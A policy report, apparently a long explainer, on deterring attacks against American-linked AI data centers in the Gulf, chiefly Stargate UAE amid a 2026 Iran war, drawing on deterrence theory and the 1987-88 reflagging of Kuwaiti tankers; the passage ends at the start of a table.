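# Protecting AI data centers in the Gulf and other partner states against attack

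## AI data centers abroad and what a red line is

An AI data center is a building or cluster of buildings filled with the specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. American companies are putting some of their largest data centers in countries that the United States is not bound by treaty to defend. The main case is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which is a short drone flight from Iran. The 2025 agreement for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi set the scale for these projects.

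If a drone hit an American-run AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the UAE might respond because the attack was on its soil, and the United States might respond because the company is American. France or Britain, which both have forces in the Gulf, might join in. Or governments might only issue angry statements. The attacker has to decide before it sees the response, so what it expects matters at least as much as what would actually happen.

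A data center's host state is the country where it stands, and its home state is the country where its owner or operator is based. A guarantor is a state that promises to protect another, or that others expect to do so. In Abu Dhabi, the United States is the home state, but whether it is also the guarantor is uncertain, and most of the difficulty comes from that uncertainty.

US policy, as described in *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is to concentrate AI power at home while getting trusted partners to build on American chips and models, so that they depend on American technology and not on China's. The second aim requires data centers abroad, and the Gulf states have money and energy to offer. By early 2026 Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for a combined 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing and had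 pledged roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Announced totals of this kind usually run well ahead of what gets built, but some data centers were already standing by March 2026, when drones struck Amazon's.

### The war that began in February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, and at the Gulf states' airports and oil facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 7 and, with Pakistan mediating, a memorandum on June 14 that provided for sixty days without hostilities and a reopened Strait of Hormuz.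 By July 15 they had resumed intense strikes, according to ABC News' *Bahrain reports interceptions of Iranian missiles, drones* (2026), and after a pause from late July they were trading fire again by September. In November Iran resumed attacks on targets in the Gulf states. Alashray's *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (2026) reported an attack on Kuwait's Ali Al Salem base on November 18, the first on that country since September, and Bahrain's third round of interceptions in a week. On November 21 an attack set fire to a civilian industrial site in Bahrain, though Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had aimed at American military positions, according to Reuters' *Bahrain says Iran strikes industrial facility as air defences intercept attacks* (2026). Five days later a drone attack in Kuwait killed two Italian technicians who worked for a defense company.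 Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, according to CNA's *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026). As of December 7, talks were stalled, American ships were blockading Iranian ports, and British maritime authorities had counted six incidents involving tankers in the region since December 4, five of them attacks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said that the path of diplomacy was not closed but that there was no trust.

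### What stands on the site

*Data Centers*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. "Near" means within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb, so a single data center can cover as much ground as a town, and its defenders need to protect all of it.

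Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, though some companies design their own chips, such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes a site in Nebraska with computing power equal to about 199,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard of comparison), 237 megawatts of electricity for the computing equipment, and a capital cost of $9 billion. That comes to around $45,000 and 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents, use 395 megawatts, and cost $15 billion. Computing power would rise to about four and a half times its current level while cost and electricity rise by about two thirds, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Each building will therefore hold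 more of the computing power that an attacker might want to destroy.

At Omaha's ratio of cost to power, the 8 to 10 gigawatts planned in the Gulf would cost $300 billion to $380 billion. This estimate is crude because prices differ and companies count gigawatts differently, but it gives the order of magnitude.

Nothing on the site works without electricity, so there are substations and transformers, and usually backup generators. The chips turn nearly all of the electricity into heat, so cooling has to run the whole time; if it stops, the operator has to shut the chips down within minutes or lose them. Fast links connect the chips to each other, and fiber-optic lines connect the site to the outside world. After the spring attacks, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, pointed out that cloud computing depends on physical infrastructure, which includes power delivery,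 cooling and fiber routes as well as the data halls. An attacker can therefore stop the chips without hitting them, by disabling the power supply or the cooling.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that can be stored in several places at once. If a missile destroys a data center and the company has a copy of the weights in Ohio, it loses its chips but keeps its model. Air defense can help only against a missile strike, because a thief can copy the weights, the most valuable thing there, without damaging the building.

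### Why nobody can hide one

Cooling equipment makes AI data centers recognizable from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that it is hard to hide the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one search. Researchers found a large patch of freshly cleared land in satellite pictures of Madison County, Mississippi, zoomed in on buildings that could have been data centers, and found that they matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling systems extend around the buildings or onto the roofs, while a warehouse of the same size doesn't need that equipment.

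Outsiders who find a data center in satellite images can also estimate how much power it draws by counting the cooling units and the fans on each one, as an Epoch AI researcher explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. From the power, they can estimate its computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes one peaceful use for this, which is checking whether countries keep future agreements on AI. But almost anyone can buy the images, and a state with a missile force can read them too. They also show where to aim, because the equipment that identifies the site stands outside its walls.

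### Training and inference

Frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced chips behind the most capable models, does two jobs, and an attack would hurt them differently.

Training a model takes many thousands of chips working for weeks or months on one shared calculation that gradually adjusts the model's weights. The chips constantly exchange results, so they usually have to be close together. Engineers save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, during the run. If a strike stops the run, the company loses the hardware and the work done since the last checkpoint. It can resume training elsewhere if it has an idle cluster of similar size, but frontier AI companies rarely do.

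Inference is the use of a finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests. Each request is small and independent, so the company can send it to any site that has a copy of the model and spare capacity. This makes inference easier to move than training, but also dependent on cables. Marks points out in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the Gulf's fiber runs through a few narrow sea corridors, chiefly the Strait of Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandab at the mouth of the Red Sea. When four Red Sea cables were cut in 2024, about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East was disrupted. Marks argues that cutting enough cables would stop inference from the Gulf even if every data center there were undamaged.

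An attacker who wants people to notice the attack would probably rather disable an inference site than ruin a training run, because customers' services would stop and the public would know within minutes. A company may not even announce that it has lost a training run.

### Red lines and deterrence

A red line is an act that a state has said or implied it will answer with force or another serious penalty. The economist Thomas Schelling described a persistent problem with such lines in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An opponent can approach in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Schelling's example was a child who has been told to stay out of the water and begins by putting his feet in.

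An attacker could test a red line around a data center in many ways. A missile strike on a hall full of chips is easy to define in advance. Harder cases include a drone that lands in the parking lot, a strike on a substation that belongs to the local utility, and a seabed cable cut by a ship whose captain says the anchor did it by accident. AGSI has urged Gulf governments to treat AI campuses, chip clusters, cable landing stations and the power systems that feed them as one class of critical infrastructure. The proposal concerns security standards and emergency planning, not retaliation, but a state that wanted to draw a red line around AI compute would first need a similar list.

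Extended deterrence is the use of threats by one state to prevent an attack on another country or its assets, rather than on its own territory. In *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988), Paul Huth tested what makes it work, using 58 cases, going back to 1885, in which one state tried to stop a threatened attack on another. The forces the protecting state could use locally at short notice, and its behavior in its last confrontation with the same attacker, mattered more than its military strength in a long war. That past behavior affected whether the attacker believed the new threat.

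The distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial goes back to Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Punishment means threatening to retaliate after an attack, while denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. Bombers that can reach the attacker's bases are mainly a means of punishment, and interceptor missiles around the target are a means of denial.

A tripwire makes the threat of punishment believable by placing people or assets where everyone expects an attack on them to draw the guarantor in. Schelling's example was the small American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. It could never have held the city against the Soviet army, but he wrote bluntly that its soldiers could die, and in a way that would have forced the United States to respond.

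An attacker may doubt such a warning, because a state that has no intention of fighting can issue the same one as a state that has. James Fearon argues in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) that a signal persuades only if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. A leader can sink costs, by spending money now on troops or equipment whatever happens later, or tie his hands, by making a commitment so public that voters and allies would punish him for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war because a leader whose hands are tied has to fight if challenged.

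### A simple model

Snyder thought that an attacker weighs four things: how much he values the objective, how likely he is to get it, how likely the various responses are, and what they would cost him. A stripped-down version fits on one line. The attacker holds back when

s × B < p × C

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what success is worth to the attacker, p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, and C is what the attacker would lose from retaliation.

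In this invented example, an attacker sends 20 drones at a data center and counts a single hit as success. The air defense fails to stop 5 percent of incoming weapons (its leak rate). If each drone's fate is independent of the others', the chance s that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The attacker values success at B = 100, would lose C = 250 in the same units if retaliation came, and puts the chance of retaliation, p, at 0.2. His expected gain, sB, is 64 and his expected loss, pC, is 50, so he attacks. Threats alone would deter him only if they raised p above 0.256.

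| Measure | What changes | s × B | p × C | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64 | 50 | Attacks |
| The guarantor makes a public promise | p rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 64 | 75 | Holds back |
| The guarantor stations troops at the site | p rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 64 | 100 | Holds back |
| The defender adds interceptors and halves the leak rate | s falls from 0.64 to 0.40 | 40 | 50 | Holds back |

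The sizes of these changes are made up, but the columns correctly show which variables each measure affects. A promise affects only p. Troops also affect p, by acting as a tripwire, and they lower s if they bring air defenses. Interceptors affect s, and a threat of heavier punishment would raise C.

If the attacker responds to the halved leak rate in the interceptor row by sending 40 drones instead of 20, s goes back up to 0.64 and the attack is worth making again. Whether that is a good trade depends on what drones and interceptors cost, which the model leaves out. It also leaves out what the attacker loses by waiting. A government under blockade may think its position gets worse every month it holds back, and it will then attack at odds that a government under less pressure would refuse.

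### Why p is the weak term

A threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker believes it, and the attacker is least likely to believe it when the target belongs to someone other than the country making the threat. Schelling argued that a threat to fight for the homeland is believable even if nobody states it, while a country has to work to make a threat to fight for anything abroad believable. Once a drone has hit a data center, retaliation can't undo the damage, and it may get some of the guarantor's people killed or widen a war. The guarantor therefore has a reason not to retaliate, and the attacker can see that in advance. Denial avoids this problem because an air defense crew that sees a drone on its screen has every reason to fire.

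The United States has responded with force when the target was plainly its own. In November Iranian drones targeted an American radar in Bahrain, and on November 17, Alashray reported, American jets fired on a Revolutionary Guards missile launch site. A commercial data center is a far worse tripwire than a radar post. Few people work in one, so a strike may well kill nobody, and the company has probably copied the weights. A local firm may own the building, an American firm the chips, and a second American firm the model that runs on them, while the customers may be Emirati banks. This makes it unclear whose property must be damaged before Washington treats the attack as one on America.

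An attacker can lower p further by denying involvement. Four days after the attack that killed the two Italians in Kuwait, Tehran was still denying responsibility, according to ABC News' *Tehran again denies responsibility for 'ambiguous' Kuwait attack* (2026). Neither Italy nor Kuwait believed the denial. But even a denial nobody believes is useful if it gives a reluctant government a reason to wait for the investigation.

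With several possible defenders, the right-hand side of the formula becomes a sum, with a separate p and C for each state that might respond. This may add less deterrence than it seems to. The host state is the most likely to feel obliged to respond but the least able to hurt a country of Iran's size. The home state is able but less obliged, and each can hope that the other will deal with it.

According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, Gulf governments believed that investing in American-led projects would shield them from geopolitical risk, and were not ready for Iran to see the same projects as American-linked targets. In the model's terms, they expected American involvement to raise p, but it raised B. CSIS found that Gulf governments were asking whether alignment with Washington had caused the threat it was meant to prevent. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran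 War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks the strikes on Amazon were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans, and that they failed. If he is right about the aim, B depends mainly on whether an attack frightens investors, rather than on how many chips it destroys, and a single drone strike might be enough to frighten them.

The war lowers p in another way. Punishment deters an attacker only if he could avoid it by not striking. In peacetime, he could avoid all of it. But Iran has been under American attack, on and off, since February, and its ports are under blockade. Unless Washington can show that hitting a data center would bring further punishment, Iran has little reason to see what it suffers as a result of the strike.

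## The 2025 agreement for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, during a visit by Donald Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest planned outside the United States. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, and its power would come from nuclear, solar and gas plants.

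Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that all data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 2 percent of national electricity. A campus drawing 5 gigawatts all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, nearly fifteen times as much. It would therefore depend on power plants and transmission lines well outside its fence, which would also need to be defended.

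On May 22, six companies announced the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. It is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build data centers in the United States. According to the announcement on the Emirati president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and network security. The announcement did not specify a task for SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

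The partners gave no price at the time, as IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* noted. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), has since put the cluster's cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion. The figures may differ because of what each source counts as a gigawatt and how it prices the chips.

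In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those at home, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also lists Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites as half of the deal. If the UAE keeps this promise, it will support at least one gigawatt in the United States for each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The United States would then lose a smaller share of its computing power if Iran destroyed the data centers in the UAE.

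### Who owns what

G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing Stargate UAE, according to *Stargate UAE progress* (The National, 2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the campus's landlord is close to being the state. However, Microsoft took a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024 and got a board seat for an American, according to McKinley's *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025).

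The chips matter more than the buildings because they cost more. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. Ownership is uncertain because the reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both could buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, and Oracle may own some of the hardware.

| Part of the project | Who holds it | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE buildings | Khazna, part of G42 | UAE |
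| Chips | Probably G42, perhaps partly Oracle | UAE, perhaps partly the United States |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Use of the computing power | OpenAI, which had not signed a lease by September 2026 | United States |
| The other 4 gigawatts | G42, in talks with American companies | Undecided |

Talal Al Kaissi of G42 said the company was in deep discussions with more American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) about those other 4 gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft and AMD among the companies in advanced talks.

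Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. If a missile destroyed that capacity, an Emirati company would probably bear most of the loss. OpenAI would lose computing power it had counted on, and Oracle would lose a site to run. The US government could still call the strike an attack on America, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when the deal was announced that American companies would operate the data centers. But it would have to argue for that view, which it would not need to do if the target were an American warship.

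### Why American companies want to build there

OpenAI alone has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026). The American grid can't easily supply that much power. New power plants and lines take much longer to build than data centers, and the International Energy Agency thinks grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data center projects. Large transformers are also scarce. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for them in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment may lengthen the wait.

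Americans also increasingly oppose having data centers near them. In a Gallup poll that AGSI cites, 70 percent opposed building one in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in the four months before its survey of June and July 2026, while Iran was firing on the Gulf. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reported, days after the November midterm elections, that OpenAI was promising to change how it builds. Residents of Abu Dhabi have no comparable way to stop a project, especially one led by a company that the president's brother controls.

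These reasons to leave America don't explain why a company would choose the Gulf. Europe has land and customers, but planning rules and energy shortages have left it well behind in building data centers, according to the Baker Institute (2026). The Gulf states have cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds willing to spend heavily, and they want the capacity quickly. They are also a source of money for AI companies. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Abu Dhabi in November 2026, the company was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). That gave OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi even if it had doubts about the site.

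The Gulf has an advantage in construction speed, but projects there can still run late. Contractors began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, and by December more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). A similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year behind schedule, according to Epoch AI.

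Customers are another reason to build in the UAE. Nearly half of humanity lives within 2,000 miles of the country, so a data center there can answer their requests with less delay than one in Texas. McKinley adds that Saudi and Emirati data rules already favored hosting inside the country, especially for government work. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that Stargate UAE would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced models. A company could train a model almost anywhere with enough power, but a ministry that has to keep its data in the UAE needs a data center there. Some of the data centers serving this demand will therefore remain within range of Iranian drones, even if companies would prefer to build elsewhere.

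### What the security terms cover

The American government controls the project mainly through chip exports, because companies need a Commerce Department license to send the most advanced chips to the UAE. Press reports before the announcement mentioned up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, but MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* notes that the official statements did not name any chips. In November 2025 the department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

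The 35,000 licensed chips are few for such a large site. IEEE ComSoc's rule of thumb is that a gigawatt runs about a million top Nvidia chips, so 35,000 would draw about 35 megawatts. Nvidia's newest racks need closer to two kilowatts per chip, which would bring the total to nearly 70 megawatts. The license therefore covers at most about a third of the first 200 megawatts, and G42 or its partners need further approvals for the rest. They would presumably also need approval to replace chips lost in an attack, so the US government would have a say in whether the site recovered.

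The licenses require G42 to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security monitors its compliance. The two governments agreed to tighten checks on who the customers are and to reserve the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters. McKinley writes that the license for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricts entry by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations.

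All this was an answer to critics who feared that the chips would end up in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that inspectors could easily check whether chips had been diverted, because AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle in a briefcase (The National, 2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, worried that the deal could undermine AI in America. In November 2026, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, the Commerce Department issued new rules against rerouting chips through third countries and renting computing power remotely to Chinese companies. Elizabeth Dent argues in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) that large gaps remain in the Gulf, and that G42's past links to China raise questions that diplomatic assurances can't settle.

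None of the published statements deals with a military attack on the campus. The Commerce Department's two statements, the White House fact sheet, the companies' joint announcement and OpenAI's post contain nothing about air defense, who would respond to a strike, or who would pay for the damage. The fact sheet mentions defense only in an item about gallium supplies for the semiconductor and defense industries and in a general sentence about the two countries' long partnership. When Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees", he meant guarantees that American technology would not leak, although in Gulf diplomacy the phrase usually means a promise to defend someone.

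Ali Bakir, a scholar of Gulf security, argued in Rest of World in March 2026, after the strikes on Amazon, that the frameworks were built for supply-chain control. The published terms support his view, since nearly every obligation in them concerns where chips go, who may use them, or where money is invested. In October 2025, McKinley had noted that such arrangements are not treaties, although he thought they were enforceable as commercial and regulatory frameworks. He also recognized that Gulf data centers could be targets, but the dangers he listed were cyber intrusion, sabotage, compromised suppliers and cut cables, and did not include missiles.

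The omission is unsurprising, because agreements about chips and investment don't normally deal with air defense. Governments can make defense promises separately, and there may also be an unpublished annex. But a secret promise to retaliate can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### The project in late 2026

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Emirati state investor Mubadala, said in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on November 23, 2026, still listed it as under construction with no working capacity. The entry projected that the first two buildings would be operating in December, but the basis for that forecast is weak because Epoch AI's latest satellite picture dates from November 2025, before the war. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, with computing power equal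 to about 2 million H100s.

Reuters reported in September that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. The site's location had not been public, although Iran's armed forces had shown a map that purported to identify it when they threatened Stargate UAE in April. The base might help protect the data center if its air defenses can cover both. But if a drone hit the data halls, Iran could say it was meant for the runway, an excuse like the one it used after the November fire in Bahrain.

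It is unclear whether OpenAI will move in. Emirati and American officials had said it would be the first tenant and eventually take 20 percent of the campus, which is all of Stargate UAE. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still had not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled (republished by MSN as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, 2026). OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper. A few days earlier, it had told Reuters that it was making good progress on infrastructure in the UAE, and G42 had said that work was going as planned.

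Both accounts can be true. G42 can build without a signed tenant, and OpenAI can praise the progress while it waits to see how the war goes. On November 2 Altman signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, but the main one was to deploy OpenAI's software across the operations of the state oil company, ADNOC, which OpenAI can do without placing any of its assets within range of drones.

Without a lease, the American stake in Stargate UAE consists mostly of its name, a plan to operate it and any hardware Oracle may own. Iran still threatened the site by name. Its American ties are therefore enough to attract an attack, but they may not oblige the United States to respond to one. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus may not be built in the same place, because Emirati officials began to reconsider the layout after Iran's attacks started.

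### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, launched in May 2025 under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 it got the same license as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, treats the two approvals as parts of one American policy, which he calls compute diplomacy. Humain's plans are far larger than its license. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, Humain has said its projects will use about 600,000 Nvidia chips and has named Elon Musk's xAI as the first customer of a data center of roughly 500 megawatts. The arrangement resembles Abu Dhabi's, with a local state-backed landlord and an American tenant.

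Saudi Arabia still works with both American and Chinese technology companies, Dent writes, and Huawei runs a cloud region in Riyadh. Washington regards these ties as a weakness, but they might also offer a little protection, because Iran has reason not to damage Chinese property. The UAE gave up any such protection when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Nobody has tested this idea, and Chinese equipment in one building would do little to protect an American data center across town. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) records that Saudi Arabia also concluded its AI and defense agreements with Washington together, during the crown prince's visit in November 2025.

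Qatar started later than the UAE and has no site on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar hosts a much larger American force than the UAE does, at Al Udeid Air Base, but so far it has much less American computing for that force to protect.

### Pax Silica

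Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025, aims to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a new accord under it, the San Francisco Declaration. The partners included the UAE, Qatar and Israel, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

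The signatories share a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure AI depends on, and of the need to safeguard them. This is much weaker than a promise to defend them, although the name sounds like a peace backed by force, as in Pax Romana, and some of the wording could suggest the same. A signatory could honor the common understanding in full by screening investors and tightening export controls, even if it did nothing when a missile hit a partner's data center. The signatories also propose five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience.

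The declaration could still be useful. The common understanding could become the list of critical infrastructure needed for a red line around AI compute, and the group on resilience could discuss how to repair damaged sites or move their work elsewhere. But Iran's government may care more about who signed the declaration than about its text, because the UAE and Qatar joined an AI pact with the two countries that attacked Iran in February.

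## The reflagged Kuwaiti tankers, 1987–88

The United States has protected a Gulf partner's commercial property before. In 1987 Iran was attacking ships that traded with Kuwait, a country the United States had no treaty obligation to defend. The United States registered eleven Kuwaiti-owned ships as American and escorted them with warships in Operation Earnest Will. The episode remains a benchmark in Iranian and American military thinking, according to NDU Press (2022), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

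### Why Kuwait asked

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. In 1984 Iraq began attacking tankers that carried Iranian oil, hoping to cut off Iran's income and force it to accept a ceasefire. Ships no longer called at Iraq's Gulf ports, so Iran retaliated against neutral ships serving the Arab states that backed Iraq. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988) lists 451 attacks by the two sides from 1981 through 1987, 179 of them in 1987, though other counts differ considerably. From September 1986 Iran concentrated on Kuwait, which was giving Iraq money and letting arms for Iraq pass through its ports.

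Kuwait first asked its neighbors for help, but they said in November 1986 that they lacked the resources. In December, Kuwait's tanker company asked the US Coast Guard how to register ships in the United States, and the Coast Guard treated this as a routine inquiry. In January 1987, the Kuwaiti government asked whether the Navy would protect such ships. It also told Washington that the Soviet Union had agreed to protect Kuwaiti tankers under the Soviet flag. Weinberger (1987), then secretary of defense, described this sequence in *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf*.

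The Soviet offer seems to have persuaded Washington to protect the tankers. Kuwait was considering putting six ships under the American flag and five under the Soviet one. On March 7 Washington offered to protect all eleven, and Kuwait accepted. Weinberger told Congress that if the United States refused, the Soviets would quickly take its place as protector of the Gulf. Mobley (2021), in *London and Washington*, adds another motive, the Reagan administration's need to repair its standing with Gulf governments, which had learned in 1986 that it had secretly supplied arms to Iran. Kuwait still chartered three Soviet tankers, each escorted by a Soviet warship.

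Kuwait's leverage came from having somewhere else to go. The UAE, having given up the Chinese alternative in AI, has less.

### What the flag covered

To fly the American flag, a ship needed an American captain and an American owner, which could be a company with an American chief executive, an American chairman and a mostly American board. The ship also had to pass a Coast Guard inspection, though the Pentagon waived some requirements for a year or two. The rest of the crew could be foreign if the ship never entered an American port. Reflagging was therefore largely a change on paper, and the ships went on carrying Kuwaiti oil for Kuwait.

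But reflagging made the tankers American in law, and the Navy had protected American-flagged ships since the country's early days. A new promise to Kuwait would have had no such history behind it. President Reagan said on June 30 that the tankers would be entitled to the same protection as other American-flagged ships (Reagan Library, 1987). In Fearon's terms, he was tying his hands, because if the Navy failed to defend these eleven ships, every owner of an American-flagged ship would have reason to doubt that it would defend his.

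The Navy's captains could practice denial on their own authority by firing on any aircraft, ship or missile battery that attacked an American-flagged merchant ship or was about to. Punishment, like anything else beyond dealing with the immediate threat, needed approval from the top of the government each time. *Additional Costs to Government* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, estimated that protecting the eleven ships cost the armed services an extra $69 million from July through September, or about $2 million per ship per month.

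Most ships in danger got no protection from the reflagging. Weinberger wrote that the Navy did not intend to protect other nations' ships unilaterally. Apart from Iran's own ships, the most frequent victims flew flags of convenience, which are the flags of countries such as Liberia and Panama that let foreign owners register cheaply. Liberia and Panama had no naval fleets to send. Many American companies had registered their ships under such flags, so they had no claim on the Navy either. Britain took a similar approach, and its Armilla patrol, which had operated in the area since 1980, protected British ships.

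A Senate staff study nevertheless called the policy "dangerously nebulous" and warned that it invited Iranian attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Report Says U.S. Can Be Drawn Into War*. It was clear which ships were protected, but not what Washington would do if Iran hit one of them.

### Iran tests the escorts

In June 1987, Weinberger judged it unlikely that Iran would openly attack an American-flagged merchant ship and more likely that it would use untraceable methods, such as mines. He was proved right on July 24, when the reflagged tanker Bridgeton hit a mine near Iran's Farsi Island while sailing in the first convoy.

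The United States sought more minesweepers, since it had few, and did not strike Iran. It asked Britain for some, but British ministers refused on July 30, partly because they doubted the American plan. They changed their minds in August and sent four minesweepers. Mobley thinks the public refusal probably encouraged Tehran.

American forces first fired on an Iranian ship in September, when they found the Iran Ajr dropping mines, according to Papers Past's *U.S. shells Iranians in Gulf flare-up*. Iran admitted the ship carried mines but denied it was laying them. Hours before the American attack, an Iranian gunboat had set a British tanker on fire.

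The clearest test came in October, when missiles hit two tankers off Kuwait on consecutive days. On October 15, one hit the Sungari, an American-owned but Liberian-flagged tanker. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Missile Strikes U.S.-Owned Tanker in Gulf* noted that American-flagged ships nearby had escaped damage. On October 16, another hit the Sea Isle City, one of the eleven reflagged ships, in Kuwaiti waters just after its escorted voyage had ended. Kuwaiti forces tried to shoot the missile down and missed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Missile Hits US-Flagged Kuwaiti Tanker* (1987), which reported at least 18 wounded.

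On October 19 four American destroyers attacked the Reshadat oil platforms, which the United States said Iran's forces had been using to track convoys and coordinate minelaying. The Americans first gave the Iranians on board 20 minutes to leave, according to the Congressional Research Service (1987). The platforms were not producing oil at the time because Iraq had already bombed them. The attack was a reprisal for the missile strike on the Sea Isle City. By the US count, that missile was the seventh of its kind in the area that year, and the United States had not retaliated this way for the first six.

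On April 14, 1988, the frigate Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine while returning from escorting a convoy. Ten sailors were hurt and the ship nearly broke apart, but nobody died. Searchers found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. Four days later, in Operation Praying Mantis, American forces attacked two more groups of oil platforms and destroyed two Iranian frigates along with other ships and aircraft.

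| Date | Ship | Flag | What hit it | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 24, 1987 | Bridgeton | United States (reflagged) | Mine | Minesweeping |
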